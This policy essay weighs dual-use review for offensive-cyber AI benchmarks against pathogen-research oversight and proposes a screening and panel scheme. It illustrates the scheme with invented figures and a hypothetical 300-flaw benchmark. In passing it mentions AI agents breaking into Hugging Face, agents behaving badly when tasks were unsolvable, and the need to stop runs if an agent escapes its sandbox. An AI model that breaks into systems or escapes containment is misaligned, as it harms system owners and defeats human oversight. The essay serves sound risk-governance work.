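The European Union's research programme, Horizon Europe, asks applicants in every field whether their results could be misused, for example in crime or terrorism. If so, they should describe precautions, such as limiting who sees the results or publishing only part of them. A benchmark team could agree at the proposal stage to release its tasks but keep its exploits private. But the check begins with the applicants' own answer, so a team that thinks of its benchmark purely as a defensive tool might truthfully write that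 it sees no potential for misuse.

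## Arguments over whether the comparison with pathogen research holds

Horizon Europe and Stanford's panel ask computer scientists about misuse without claiming that software is like a virus, but a few scholars make that comparison directly. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, argue that research on powerful language models should count as dual-use research of concern. One objection is that pathogens exist in nature, while people invent AI systems. Grinbaum and Adomaitis reply that scientists also engineered the bird flu strains that spread between ferrets.

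Brenneis (2025) argues in *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* that because AI is hard to govern, precautions must come early in a project, such as checklists, pre-registration (recording a study's plan before starting it) and ethics committees similar to those in medicine. *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery* (2026) suggests that funders may have to require safety tests, access limits and activity logs for AI agents that use biological or cyber tools. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, by Happe, Cito and Wachter, is the closest of the three to the subject of benchmarks. It proposes oversight similar to biosafety levels for the most dangerous hacking research, and opposes openly publishing a model that could sabotage critical infrastructure by itself.

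None of these proposals is mainly about benchmarks, and Grinbaum and Adomaitis's first recommendation is to build standard benchmarks for deliberate abuse. Anyone who uses their argument to justify reviewing such tests must therefore show that the tests are a hazard as well as a safeguard. The training experiments partly support this, but several differences between software and pathogens could still make life-science review a poor model.

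### Patches and vaccines

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) ask whether publishing a piece of knowledge helps attackers or defenders more. They think publishing software flaws often helps defenders, because a developer can usually write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it. But some viruses, such as HIV, still have no vaccine, so publishing a way to make a similar virus would do little for defenders.

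They also give an example from outside biology. In 2003 a computer security researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the master-key system in each building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible because publishing flaws, a custom that works well for software, had left their customers with an expensive problem.

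A benchmark made of old, repaired flaws looks much more like the software case, but patching the flaws does not remove the skill a model can learn from them. Someone who writes an exploit for a single program can warn its developer and wait for a fix. Happe, Cito and Wachter point out that this is hardly possible for a general-purpose hacking agent, which has no particular target. A training set has the same problem.

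But defenders can also use offensive cyber skills. Mozilla counted 423 security fixes for Firefox in April 2026, about 20 times the monthly average for 2025, after it began using Claude Mythos Preview to look for flaws. This is good evidence that offensive ability can make software safer when the defender has a strong model and staff to act on its findings.

Smaller projects may struggle to keep up. Over the long term, 15% of the security reports sent to cURL, a networking tool that billions of devices use, were valid. That share fell to 5% in 2025 as people submitted AI-generated mistakes, and the project stopped paying for reports in early 2026. The quality of reports then improved so much that the maintainers were spending hours a day on good ones. A report protects users only after someone writes a fix and users install it.

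Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication is more likely to harm security in AI than in ordinary computer security, mainly because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch, such as trusting a familiar voice on the telephone. This conclusion does not apply directly to offensive-cyber benchmarks, which mostly concern software and so probably have more defensive value than the AI research Shevlane and Dafoe had in mind.

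### Free copies and costly laboratories

Unlike a paper about a dangerous virus, a benchmark is ready to use once downloaded. Happe, Cito and Wachter see more reason for concern than in biology because AI tools are cheap to spread, while the expense of a laboratory limits the abuse of biological research. Cheap copying also makes a release practically irreversible, so a review has to come before it.

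*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes access controls on new biological datasets that could teach AI models to design dangerous viruses. This is a closer parallel to benchmark review than the July 2026 policy, because it treats the data as the hazard. The lowest of the proposal's five levels covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions, while the highest covers data on changes that make potential pandemic viruses more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity.

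The evidence on training biological models resembles the evidence on cyber training. Leaving viral data out of training made two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, worse at tasks involving viruses. When researchers later trained Evo 2 on viruses that infect humans, it got better at predicting sequences it had not seen and at identifying COVID-19 variants that escape immunity.

The argument for controlling data is strongest when the data is hard to replace. Bloomfield and colleagues note that biological data is relatively expensive to produce and requires expertise, whereas computing power and coding skills are widely available. Cyber tasks are much easier to replace because software can now generate them. Withholding a set of pathogen measurements might delay an attacker for years, but a competent group might need only a few days to make up for another 200 withheld hacking tasks. This difference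 is a strong argument against reviewing every cyber dataset, though it applies less to a new task generator or a collection of difficult, original exploits.

### A field without a list of agents

Someone deciding whether a laboratory needed review could once start by checking a list of 15 pathogens and toxins. Hacking has no equivalent list, because any widely used program may contain a dangerous flaw, and the flaws change every week.

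However, biologists have become less attached to lists. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues, in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, repeat an earlier criticism that pathogen lists are "both too specific and too ambiguous" for many of their uses. They accept that a list provides a clear rule, but warn that it can create a false sense of security and miss new technology. They want evaluators to ask what an AI model enables someone to do, such as making a virus more transmissible, regardless of the virus. The July 2026 policy also had no list of agents, so the lack of one in computing cannot be a decisive objection to the comparison.

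The harder problem is writing a definition that selects only a few projects. Grinbaum and Adomaitis rewrite the seven biological effects for language models, but their versions are very broad. "Alters the host range" becomes a fall in cost that lets more people misuse a model. "Disrupts immunity" includes the failure of watermarks and fact-checking software to keep up with AI-generated text. Almost any cheap and capable model would meet several of these criteria, so a committee would probably have too many projects to review them well. Grinbaum and Adomaitis acknowledge a similar failure in biology, where official guidelines that asked scientists to consider "highly unlikely but still credible" scenarios had little lasting effect on their work.

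AI companies have written narrower definitions for their own use. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, identifies two thresholds that most members share. A model crosses the first if it significantly helps people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and the second if it can complete an attack from start to finish without human intervention. Nearly every company also treats finding previously unknown flaws as a major step.

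These definitions describe models, but a reviewer could adapt them to benchmarks by asking whether training on one moves a model noticeably closer to either threshold. The forum admits that there is no agreed meaning of "significant" help, so the reviewer would still have to use judgement, though in cyber, at least, an experiment before release can inform it.

### The tradition of open disclosure

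Security researchers have reasons beyond habit for preferring openness, and AI researchers have borrowed them. In February 2019 OpenAI held back the larger versions of its GPT-2 language model because people might use them to mass-produce fake text. It called this an experiment in "responsible disclosure", a term from security. Two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version to show that withholding the model was futile. One of them noted that security researchers often delay publication for only about a month, while OpenAI was delaying for several. A month's delay is useful in security because it gives the developer time to write a patch, but no patch existed for convincing fake text.

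The security community has also experienced bad regulation. When governments added intrusion software to the Wassenaar export controls in 2013, researchers, software vendors and companies that run bug bounty programmes objected that the rules would obstruct routine work, such as reporting a flaw to someone in another country. After protests between 2015 and 2017, the United States declined to adopt the original text, and the controls were narrowed. Happe, Cito and Wachter still favour international rules, but they want narrow definitions and explicit exemptions for research, and they want security researchers to help draft the rules.

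Restrictions can also hinder defenders who need to act quickly. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face tried to investigate with an Anthropic model, but the model's cyber safeguards blocked its requests, so it switched to an open-weight model. That restriction was on a model rather than a benchmark, but a security team waiting for permission to use a gated dataset could have the same problem.

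These are good reasons to publish by default, but they do not show that existing customs are enough, since few of the papers in Happe and Cito's audit reported a concrete measure against misuse.

### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

The US government also has a tradition of keeping research open. In September 1985 President Reagan issued *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), a directive usually known as NSDD-189. It states that "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". If national security requires control over federally funded research at universities and laboratories, the funding agency must classify the work. The White House announcement (Reagan Library, 1985) presented the policy as a response to widespread concern that keeping technology from adversaries could also restrict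 open scientific exchange.

The adversary at the time was the Soviet bloc. A 1982 study, which the physicist Dale Corson chaired, had found that open university research contributed little to the technology the Soviet Union was acquiring. According to the National Academies, the study also identified a small "gray area" in which restrictions short of classification might be appropriate. Research would fall in this area if it met four conditions:

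1. It was dual-use or had a direct military application.
2. The technology was moving quickly from basic science to use.
3. Publication could give adversaries a short-term military benefit.
4. Only the United States or friendly countries had the information.

An offensive-cyber benchmark easily meets the first two conditions and may meet the third. A benchmark built from public bug reports fails the fourth, though one with original exploits might pass. So even in 1982, whether the other side already had the information was an essential part of the question. The Reagan administration chose not to impose controls on the gray area, and later officials reaffirmed the directive after the September 2001 attacks and again in 2010.

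The directive covers a university benchmark built with a federal grant, because it defines fundamental research to include applied engineering whose results scientists ordinarily publish. It does not cover industrial product development or work without federal money. An agency is supposed to decide whether to classify research before it awards the grant, when the benchmark's tasks do not yet exist. Classifying a benchmark would also defeat much of its purpose, since most outside researchers could not use it or check the grader. The government mostly cannot classify privately built benchmarks, because it can classify only information that it owns, controls or has had produced. There are exceptions for nuclear weapons and patents.

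Some forms of review fit the directive better than others. A funder can decline to pay for a benchmark, or ask applicants how they plan to release it, without restricting completed research. An order to withhold a finished, unclassified benchmark would conflict with the directive's ban on restricting the "conduct or reporting" of such research, unless a statute allowed it. Partly because of that exception, the directive is not an absolute guarantee. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned of a loophole in the directive and its accompanying memorandum. A later president could also change the directive, since it is a presidential policy.

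### Companies that take no grants

The strongest offensive models come from companies, which can build private benchmarks with their own money. Grinbaum and Adomaitis concede that the usual pressure from funders would not work on these companies, and that a dual-use framework for AI would lack "teeth". Rules in one country might also have little effect on developers in another.

This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to slow the growth of offensive skill through research grants, but less so for a review of what gets published. A benchmark that stays inside a company gives outsiders no new material, so its main risks are accidents during testing and the improvement of the company's own models. Controlling those risks requires rules for companies, whatever universities do.

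Companies also use benchmarks that other people built. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited in their model reports. Anthropic has cited CyberGym, and Amazon, Anthropic and Meta have cited Cybench. Reviewing public benchmarks would therefore cover some of the tests that leading developers use, even if reviewers had no power over the developers themselves.

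Rules that begin with a funder can also spread. Bloomfield and colleagues note that before legislatures acted, NIH developed protections for human subjects at its own research hospital and worked with a panel of experts on safety guidelines for genetic engineering. They still think rules that bind only grantees are inadequate, and for pathogen data they want Congress to create an independent board whose rules apply to every scientist. Nobody has shown that offensive-cyber benchmarks are dangerous enough to need such a board, but a voluntary or grant-based scheme would leave gaps in coverage.

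### Tests that developers and governments need

Companies often have no better way to find out how dangerous a model is than to run an offensive-cyber benchmark, whereas a flu experiment is seldom the only way to find out how dangerous flu research has become. A review that discouraged these benchmarks could therefore increase the risk it was meant to reduce.

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) make a similar argument about governments. In January 2025 the US Department of Commerce issued export rules that treated computing power as a stand-in for danger. Within four months it announced that it would withdraw them, citing burdens on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. Gupta and Reddie think the rules were easy to abandon because officials had never specified the harm they wanted to prevent. They want governments to regularly test what AI systems can do, including whether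 they can write working exploits, so that the results can justify a control or show that it is unnecessary.

Gupta and Reddie propose running the tests on a secure government computer system with no outside connection. The government would publish how it built the tests and the overall results, with narrow omissions for security. The evaluators would be independent of the companies, because a company that grades itself can define danger in a way that suits it. Gupta and Reddie recognise that a central facility could become a bottleneck and that developers could still optimise for its tests.

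Publishing a benchmark in full can make measurement worse, because models may learn the answers in training, as the Frontier Model Forum warns. Keeping some tasks private helps prevent this. BlueDot's *Navigating dual-use projects in biosecurity*, advice for people taking a biosecurity course, adds that malicious users could run a benchmark to find the model that suits them best. They could do this without training anything. Public scores could help them in the same way, but hiding the scores would deprive defenders and the public of a warning.

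The forum's members generally base threshold decisions on several kinds of evidence, since one evaluation is unlikely to be enough. A short delay to one benchmark would usually do little damage, but holding up most independent benchmarks for several months would do a lot.

### A simple model of release

All of these arguments affect one of three quantities. Let *M* be the gain in measurement from releasing a benchmark, *D* the gain to defenders and *A* the gain to attackers, each compared with what would happen without the release. The net value is:

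*V* = *M* + *D* − *A*

Attackers gain less if they would have had equivalent material anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this counterfactual possession. If *A*₀ is what attackers would gain if they had nothing similar, and *s* is the share of that gain they would get without the release, then:

*A* = *A*₀ × (1 − *s*)

Suppose that open release is worth 20 points for measurement and 15 for defenders, and that *A*₀ is 70 points of harm. Suppose also that giving the benchmark only to vetted users keeps 16 of the measurement points and 9 of the defenders' points, but cuts the attackers' gain to a fifth. These numbers are invented only to show how the sign can change.

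| Share attackers would have anyway | Attackers' gain from open release | Net value of open release | Net value of gated release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | −35 | +11 |
| 50% | 35 | 0 | +18 |
| 90% | 7 | +28 | +23.6 |

With these numbers, open release of the benchmark does more harm than good when *s*, the share of the gain that attackers would have anyway, is below 50%, and more good than harm when it is above 50%. But gated release is still better at 60%, and open release becomes the best choice only when *s* reaches about 82%. A builder who shows that publication does more good than harm has therefore not shown that full publication is best. Shevlane and Dafoe similarly recommend comparing the available ways to publish, since the insights, the code and the data may help different people.

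The share *s* is an average over very different attackers. A well-funded state agency could probably build its own tasks, and a complete novice might not know how to use them. Shevlane and Dafoe expect the greatest gains in the "Goldilocks zone" between them, among people who can apply the material but could not have produced it. For a benchmark, this might be a criminal group that can rent a GPU and train an open model but has no expert who can build a reliable grader. Builders who argue that foreign governments already have better material may be right about those governments but still overlook this group.

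Builders also often argue that someone else will soon publish something similar. Shevlane and Dafoe would disregard this argument, because every team could use it to excuse its own release. They suggest asking which decision one would want the whole field to make. This is a sensible question for a funder or conference that sets policy for many teams. It is less useful when the likely publisher is a company or foreign group not bound by the policy, because the material will reach attackers whatever the field decides.

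If the equivalent material is public, defenders have it too. In the 90% case, if defenders would also get nine-tenths of their gain without the release, *D* falls from 15 to 1.5 and the net value of open release falls from 28 to 14.5. The net value remains positive because researchers still benefit from a shared test. The model leaves out the broader benefits of open science, which could justify releasing a benchmark with a slightly negative score. It also weights every point of harm equally, although a small chance of a disabled power grid may deserve more caution than many minor thefts.

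### Which differences defeat the case for review

The strongest objection is that attackers already have equivalent material. This is probably true of many ordinary puzzles and simple collections of public bug reports, and when it is, there is little reason to review the release. Someone still has to establish that it is true, which may require a brief check by a person outside the team.

The need for fast, independent measurement rules out any review scheme that refuses benchmarks by default or takes months to decide. Grant conditions could not control offensive skill as a whole, because private companies can develop it without grants. Neither point justifies letting a university team release a new collection of working exploits without asking anyone.

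The other differences only change what the reviewers should do. Software can be patched, so reviewers can worry less about repaired flaws and more about the skill a model could learn from them. Files are easy to copy, so reviewers have to decide before the files go online. Without a list of agents, they need a definition based on measured ability. The open tradition and the 1985 directive favour publishing by default, so reviewers who want something withheld should have to explain why, and should withhold as little as possible.

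## A review scheme for benchmark builders and funders, tested on an example

A review scheme for offensive-cyber benchmarks should clear most of them quickly and leave reviewers time for the few that could help attackers a lot. It could easily repeat the mistakes of life-science review, because benchmark builders and funders face many of the same pressures. The table lists eight documented weaknesses and a suggested remedy for each. The evidence for the problems is usually stronger than the evidence that the remedies work.

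| Weakness | How it would appear with benchmarks | Remedy | Support for the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-identification | A builder sees the benchmark as purely defensive and answers "no concern" | Factual questions, plus random audits of "no concern" answers | Some experience with better questions, but no test of audits |
| Reviewer disagreement | One panel would withhold the exploits and another would publish them | Private ratings before discussion, default rules and measured uplift | Partial: security experts mostly agree on which attack material is risky |
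| Thin expertise | A university committee sees one benchmark every few years | One specialist panel that many institutions share | Good arguments, but no trial |
| Late detection | Reviewers first see the tasks after they are online | Review of the design, then of the finished files before release | The best of the eight: some researchers changed their projects after early review |
| Conflicts of interest | Builders want a paper and funders want results | Reviewers from outside both groups | Common practice, but nobody has measured the effect |
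| Secrecy | Outsiders cannot tell what reviewers cleared, or why | Named members, yearly counts and short public reasons | Federal auditors recommend more openness, but nobody has measured the effect |
| Over-capture | Harmless quizzes wait in the same queue as working exploits | Exemptions, narrow criteria and a deadline | Simple arithmetic supports it, but real error rates are unknown |
| A funding hook that misses private work | A company that takes no grants can ignore the funder's rules | Conference and employer rules, and laws for the worst risks | Weak outside universities |

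Life-science proposals have the same shortage of evidence. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* (Zhang, 2026) recommends standard screening questions, closer review of riskier projects, a national panel for difficult cases and graded access to sensitive data. Zhang rates the support for screening and institutional review as "consensus-based", meaning that several authorities recommend them. Support for safeguards on publication comes mostly from Zhang's own synthesis.

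### Questions with checkable answers

If a form's questions about risk are general, applicants can easily play it down. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021) describes a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list risks with a grant application. Most listed relatively minor ones, such as laboratory safety. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) report in *ESR* that early applicants to Stanford's ethics panel named possible harms but argued they were unlikely. The organisers changed the form so that applicants also had to explain how they would reduce each harm.

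Factual questions leave less room for this. For example, *Bounded Reasoning*, a 2026 paper on cyber defence, answers "not applicable" to the NeurIPS question about safeguards because its attacker is a small program on an artificial network, a reason that a reader can check. *KaliBench* answers "yes" and refers to its own ethics statement, so a reader still has to decide whether the precautions described there are adequate.

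A screen for benchmarks could ask four questions:

1. Does the release include an environment that runs attacks and grades them automatically?
2. Does it include exploits, or proofs of concept that come close to exploits, that are not already public?
3. Do any of the tasks use flaws that developers have not yet patched?
4. Does it include a tool that generates new graded tasks, or agent software that makes models much better at attacking?

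A benchmark with four "no" answers would need no further review, which would exempt most written quizzes. If only question 1 gets a "yes", one security specialist could do a short check. Any other "yes" would send the project to a full panel. This tiered screening should avoid the pattern of "limited oversight of much research and substantial oversight of limited research" that a contributor to *Getting Serious About Improving Biosafety*, in Issues in Science and Technology, sees in biology.

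Builders should answer the questions more than once. *Dual-Use Quickscan*, an online questionnaire for life scientists, is meant for use when scientists apply for a grant, after important changes or unexpected results, and before publication. A benchmark team might plan to collect only inputs that crash a program but end up with working exploits, which could make its first answers out of date.

### What a screen would catch and miss

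Suppose funders receive 1,000 proposals, of which 10 are truly concerning. The screen sends 70% of those 10 to the panel, along with 5% of the other 990:

- True flags: 10 × 0.70 = 7
- False flags: 990 × 0.05 ≈ 50
- Misses: 10 − 7 = 3

The panel therefore reads about 57 proposals instead of 1,000, but only 12% of those 57 are concerning. A stricter screen would catch more of the concerning proposals but also flag more harmless ones.

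| Truly concerning, out of 1,000 | Screen catches | Screen wrongly flags | True flags | False flags | Misses | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 5% | 7 | 50 | 3 | 12% |
| 10 | 90% | 15% | 9 | 149 | 1 | 6% |
| 1 | 70% | 5% | 0.7 | 50 | 0.3 | 1% |

In this example, the stricter screen finds two more concerning projects but sends the panel about 99 more false alarms. That might be worthwhile if a miss could lead to attacks on hospitals, but not if a miss would only save a criminal a few days' work. All these rates are invented, because nobody has measured them for benchmarks. A funder could start measuring them by having specialists read every proposal for a year and comparing their judgements with the screen's results.

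Wrongly flagging a project is much less serious if it leads to a conversation instead of a ban. Stanford's panel asked 16 of its first 41 teams to respond to its comments, and three of them went through more than one round. The panel eventually supported all 41 projects.

The screen clears about 943 proposals, including the three misses. If auditors read a random 25% of them, the most that the July 2026 biology policy allows in a year, they would read about 236. The chance that these include at least one of the three misses is 1 − 0.75³, or about 58%, and the auditors would still have to recognise it. Random audits are therefore better for estimating how much the screen misses and for discouraging careless answers than for catching particular projects. A funder that wants to catch more could choose more of its audits from benchmarks with automatic graders, where misses are more likely.

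### A shared panel that can run tests

A panel needs enough technical knowledge to see which part of a project provides the skill. In *Restricting the Model, Missing the System*, Riegler, Schwall and colleagues (2026) built supporting programs around a very small language model. The model and programs together found all nine flaws the team had planted in a target. Without the handcrafted parts, the same model found none when the test required a crash, and two when it only had to cite the right line of code. A reviewer who studied the model and the tasks but ignored the supporting programs would have missed the most important part.

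The panel should also be able to test builders' claims. One of Stanford's applicant teams wanted to build AI models that analyse satellite and similar images for environmental purposes. The team argued that the project would add little to mass surveillance because authoritarian states could already collect the data they needed. Stanford's reviewers noticed that this assumed such states would prefer other data, but they did not require the team to respond. Benchmark builders often argue that attackers already have something equivalent. A specialist panel could check this by training one copy of an open model on the new tasks and another on public ones, then comparing their scores.

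Stanford's procedure is otherwise a good model. At least two people read each proposal, one from the applicant's broad field and one with a different perspective, and each rates their concern from 1 to 5. The panel then meets to discuss the proposals with the highest ratings. For benchmarks, one reader might know exploits and the other model training. Both should record their ratings before they talk.

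Offensive AI security is a small field, so a panel will struggle to find experts who have no ties to a builder. Members should withdraw when a colleague, recent collaborator or direct competitor submits a benchmark, and the panel may need to bring in reviewers from other countries. Stanford kept its reviewers' first comments anonymous to protect relations between colleagues. A benchmark panel could do the same and still publish its full membership list.

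Too much secrecy can damage a panel's reputation. *H5N1*, an account of the 2011 to 2012 bird-flu review, describes misunderstandings and inaccurate leaks that the federal advisory board could not correct without breaking confidentiality. It proposes replacing the board with an independent presidential commission. But *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* warns that openness can expose scientists to attacks from people who see their work as a conspiracy. A short public statement, such as "we withheld 40 exploits until developers fix the flaws", would explain a decision without revealing the exploits or the reviewer's name.

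### Reporting what a test reveals

Sometimes a benchmark's results need attention more urgently than its files do. If a test shows that a model can break into systems that everyone thought secure, the people who defend those systems need to know, and withholding the tasks will not make the model weaker.

*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024) proposes a reporting channel based loosely on how security researchers report software flaws. AI companies, hired evaluators and independent researchers could use it, so a benchmark builder would qualify. They would send evidence of a dangerous capability to a coordinator, preferably in government. The coordinator would sort the reports and pass the important ones to defenders, such as the agency responsible for the threatened systems.

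In their example, a company discovers partway through training that its model is much better than earlier ones at attacking critical infrastructure. The company tells the coordinator, which alerts the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. CISA confirms the result while the company tightens its security, and the two then use the model to find flaws for operators to patch. A year later, a hostile country builds a similar model, but its attacks have little effect. This outcome depends on defenders having a year's head start and operators patching quickly, and neither may happen.

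O'Brien and colleagues interviewed 66 experts, many of whom complained that definitions of dangerous capabilities were too vague. They also found reasons people might not report. Companies worry about leaks and regulators, some employees and contractors have signed non-disclosure agreements, and independent researchers may not know whom to tell. Losing their reports would be serious, if biology is any guide. A former FBI agent, writing in Issues in Science and Technology, recalls that the earliest warning signs came from scientists, such as a graduate student who noticed an unexpected pattern, and never from lists or fixed rules.

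When O'Brien and colleagues wrote, a 2023 executive order required limited reporting in the United States. They doubted that the order's legal basis could support a permanent system and asked Congress to create one. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Established bodies such as the CERT Coordination Center take reports of flaws in particular products. They are useful for an unpatched bug, but when a model's hacking skill improves generally, no single developer can fix the problem.

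### Who could require each step

Funders are best placed to require a design review, because they can withhold money until the team completes one. Rappert notes that in 2005 two British research councils and the Wellcome Trust adopted procedures for grant applications involving research that could be misused. A benchmark funder could make the release plan a condition of the grant and pay for the panel, the training tests and secure storage. If it adds duties without money, institutions will probably end up with overworked staff and more paperwork, as they did in biology.

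Conferences can require review of the finished benchmark and ask authors to keep its sensitive parts offline until the panel decides. They could also audit a sample of "not applicable" answers. Several conferences could accept the same panel's decision, so that a rejected team could not submit to another of them. But conference rules apply only to people who want to publish there.

Employers control the computers teams use to build and run the tests. A university or company can require proper containment, name someone with the authority to stop a run, and protect staff who report a problem. It could also sign up to the shared panel voluntarily.

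Only the state can require review at a company that takes no grants and doesn't care about conferences. It would probably need a new law to do so, just as the US government needs one to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research. A law requiring review of every hacking puzzle would be hard to justify on present evidence. Governments would have a better case for requiring companies to report serious accidents during cyber tests, for protecting whistleblowers and for running the reporting channel.

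### An invented benchmark of 300 flaws

Suppose a university group uses a federal computer-science grant to build a benchmark of 300 real vulnerabilities in widely used software. Every task has a sandbox, a grader and a reference exploit. Developers have patched 260 of the vulnerabilities but not the other 40.

Neither the 2014 nor the 2026 American policy would cover the benchmark. The first step in NIH's summary of the 2014 policy is to check whether the research involves a listed agent. The benchmark involves none, so the review ends there. Even if the university had a large medical school with federal life-science money, the policy would cover only the university's work on those agents, as NIH's *Implementation of the U.S. Government Policy for Institutional Oversight of Life Sciences* (2014) explains.

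In 2013 the government asked the public whether the rules should also cover computer-only experiments on the biology of the listed agents. Two comments supported the idea and two asked for more guidance, according to the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice Response to Comments and Notice of Final Action* (2014). The final policy left these experiments out, and even the wider version would not have covered software flaws.

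Both of the 2026 policy's definitions of gain-of-function research require "a biological agent". The benchmark would fall outside them even if one of its 300 flaws were in a DNA synthesiser's software, because the group would not be creating or modifying an organism or toxin.

Under the scheme proposed here, the group answers "yes" to questions 1, 2 and 3 when it applies for the grant, so the proposal goes to the panel. The panel approves the project on four conditions:

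- The group reports the 40 unpatched flaws to their developers immediately, without waiting for the paper.
- It stores the reference exploits separately, on machines that the tested agents cannot reach.
- It keeps the sandboxes off the internet, gives them no shared services, and names someone who must stop a run if an agent gets out.
- It plans from the start to keep some tasks private for later testing.

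The panel does not ask the group to drop the exploits, because they prove that the tasks are solvable. The events of July 2026 showed how agents can behave when many tasks are unsolvable.

When the benchmark is finished, the panel measures how much training on it could improve a model. The panel trains one copy of an open model on 200 of the patched tasks and another on 200 similar public tasks, then tests both on 100 new tasks based on different programs. Suppose the first copy solves 46 and the second solves 43. If the two results are independent, the margin of error on the three-point difference is about plus or minus 14 points. Training on the benchmark might therefore help no more than training on public tasks, or it might add as much as 17 points more. The panel can rule out a huge extra gain but not a moderate one, and more test tasks would narrow the range.

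It then makes a separate decision about each component.

| Component | Decision | Next review |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes and graders for 200 patched flaws | Publish, with advice on containment | When much stronger models appear |
| Sandboxes and graders for the other 60 patched flaws | Keep private for independent testing | After one year |
| Exploits for patched flaws, if already public | Publish | None |
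| Exploits for patched flaws, if new | Give to vetted users only | After one year |
| All material for the 40 unpatched flaws | Withhold, and tell the developers | When a patch is out and users have had time to install it |
| Agents' own exploits and full records of attempts | Treat like the reference exploit for the same flaw | With that exploit |
| Scores on all 300 tasks | Publish, with one combined score for the unpatched flaws | None |

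The hardest decision is whether to publish the graders. They are the most useful part for training, and the test doesn't rule out a moderate gain. But similar graded tasks are already public, and outside researchers need the graders to check the benchmark. Publishing them is reasonable on this evidence, though a cautious panel might limit them to vetted users. If the new tasks had added 30 points more than the public ones, vetted access would be the better choice.

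The group keeps 60 patched tasks private so that models cannot memorise them. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) argues for publishing much more evaluation data, but accepts private test items, access for registered researchers and delayed release. It recommends announcing the schedule and conditions in advance. One extra success on the 60 private tasks changes a model's score by less than two percentage points, so the group could later compare progress on public and private tasks.

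The new exploits would rank at the top of the weaponization scale. The panel restricts them even though the flaws are old, because some users will not have installed the patches and weaker models could learn from complete solutions. The restriction may not be useful for long. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), Claude Mythos Preview wrote working exploits for 157 of the 898 flaws in *ExploitGym*. OpenAI's later figures imply that at least one model had solved 700 of the tasks by the summer. The counts cover different models and numbers of attempts, but they are a good reason for the restriction to expire after a year unless the panel renews it.

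*P2Patch* (2026), a project on automatic software repair, is a precedent for handling the example's 40 unpatched flaws. It withheld the triggering inputs for 18 of 40 sets of tests because developers had not confirmed a fix. It will release each set once a fix is out or the software's maintainers agree that release is safe, and researchers can ask for access before then. It also withheld four sets for flaws that were already fixed, because the same test programs could reach an unfixed one. The panel should therefore check whether any of the 260 patched tasks would reveal one of the 40 unpatched flaws.

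If a developer has done nothing after the usual 90 days, the group could publish a warning that helps users protect themselves, but should still withhold the working exploit. It should also avoid publishing a score for each unpatched program. *P2Patch* gives such scores, but in a test of attacks, criminals would learn from them which programs a model can break into.

Outsiders would get 200 complete tasks on the first day and see results for all 300. The containment advice would need updating as models improve. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* points out that a user can put a stronger model into an unchanged tool and defeat safeguards that were adequate at release.

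### Delay

Stanford's funder had to add time to its grant schedule for the ethics panel, and a benchmark funder would have to do the same for early review. A delay of a few weeks matters little if the group then spends many months building tasks, and changing a plan is easier than rebuilding 300 tasks.

A delay just before release is more harmful because models improve quickly. The panel should have 30 days, the limit for urgent cases under the July 2026 biology policy. If it misses the deadline, the group could publish the sandboxes and graders for patched flaws but keep the new exploits restricted. The group should be able to publish scores without waiting for the panel, so that a slow review can't delay a warning about a dangerous model. The unpatched flaws will often need a 90-day wait anyway.

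### Cost

If two reviewers each spend 10 hours on each of the 57 flagged proposals, the panel needs 1,140 hours a year, or about two-thirds of one full-time job at 1,700 working hours a year. Reviewing all 1,000 proposals this carefully would take almost 12 full-time reviewers. The panel would also need money for training tests, secure storage and audits, and good exploit developers are expensive.

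A government reporting channel would cost more. O'Brien and colleagues estimate about $8 million a year for a 15-person office that handles 100 to 1,000 reports, or $8,000 to $80,000 per report. Much of that would pay for secure systems, training and work with other agencies. A funder could set up the panel first and leave the larger office to the government.

Review would take some of researchers' time. *Oversight of Pathogen Research Must Be Carefully Calibrated and Clearly Defined* warns that vague rules lead to "abundant unnecessary review". In the 2013 consultation on biology, 11 of the 18 comments about a wider scope supported keeping or narrowing the government's proposed scope. One institution that already reviewed a much broader range of work said that a wider scope would add no burden. This is a single case, but it suggests that review becomes easier once it is routine. The four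 questions would take most benchmark teams a few minutes.

### Work that moves into private hands

Strict review could lead some teams to stop publishing openly. A student might post a benchmark anonymously, and a company might keep its own private. Outsiders would then lose a test they could check, while the company could still train a model on it.

For university researchers this risk is probably small, because they need grants and papers and would usually only have to fill in a short form. The panel could also help them by contacting unresponsive developers, storing restricted files securely and checking who asks for access. In a survey, researchers who had been through Stanford's ethics review were willing to repeat it, but only 23 of the 35 lead researchers responded, and a few of those interviewed had applied partly because the programme included the review.

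Companies that never planned to publish would gain little from such help. Employer rules and accident-reporting laws might make their tests safer, but would not make their benchmarks public. Funders should therefore count the public benchmarks released before and after the scheme starts. If the number falls sharply and builders blame the review, the panel should narrow the questions that trigger it.
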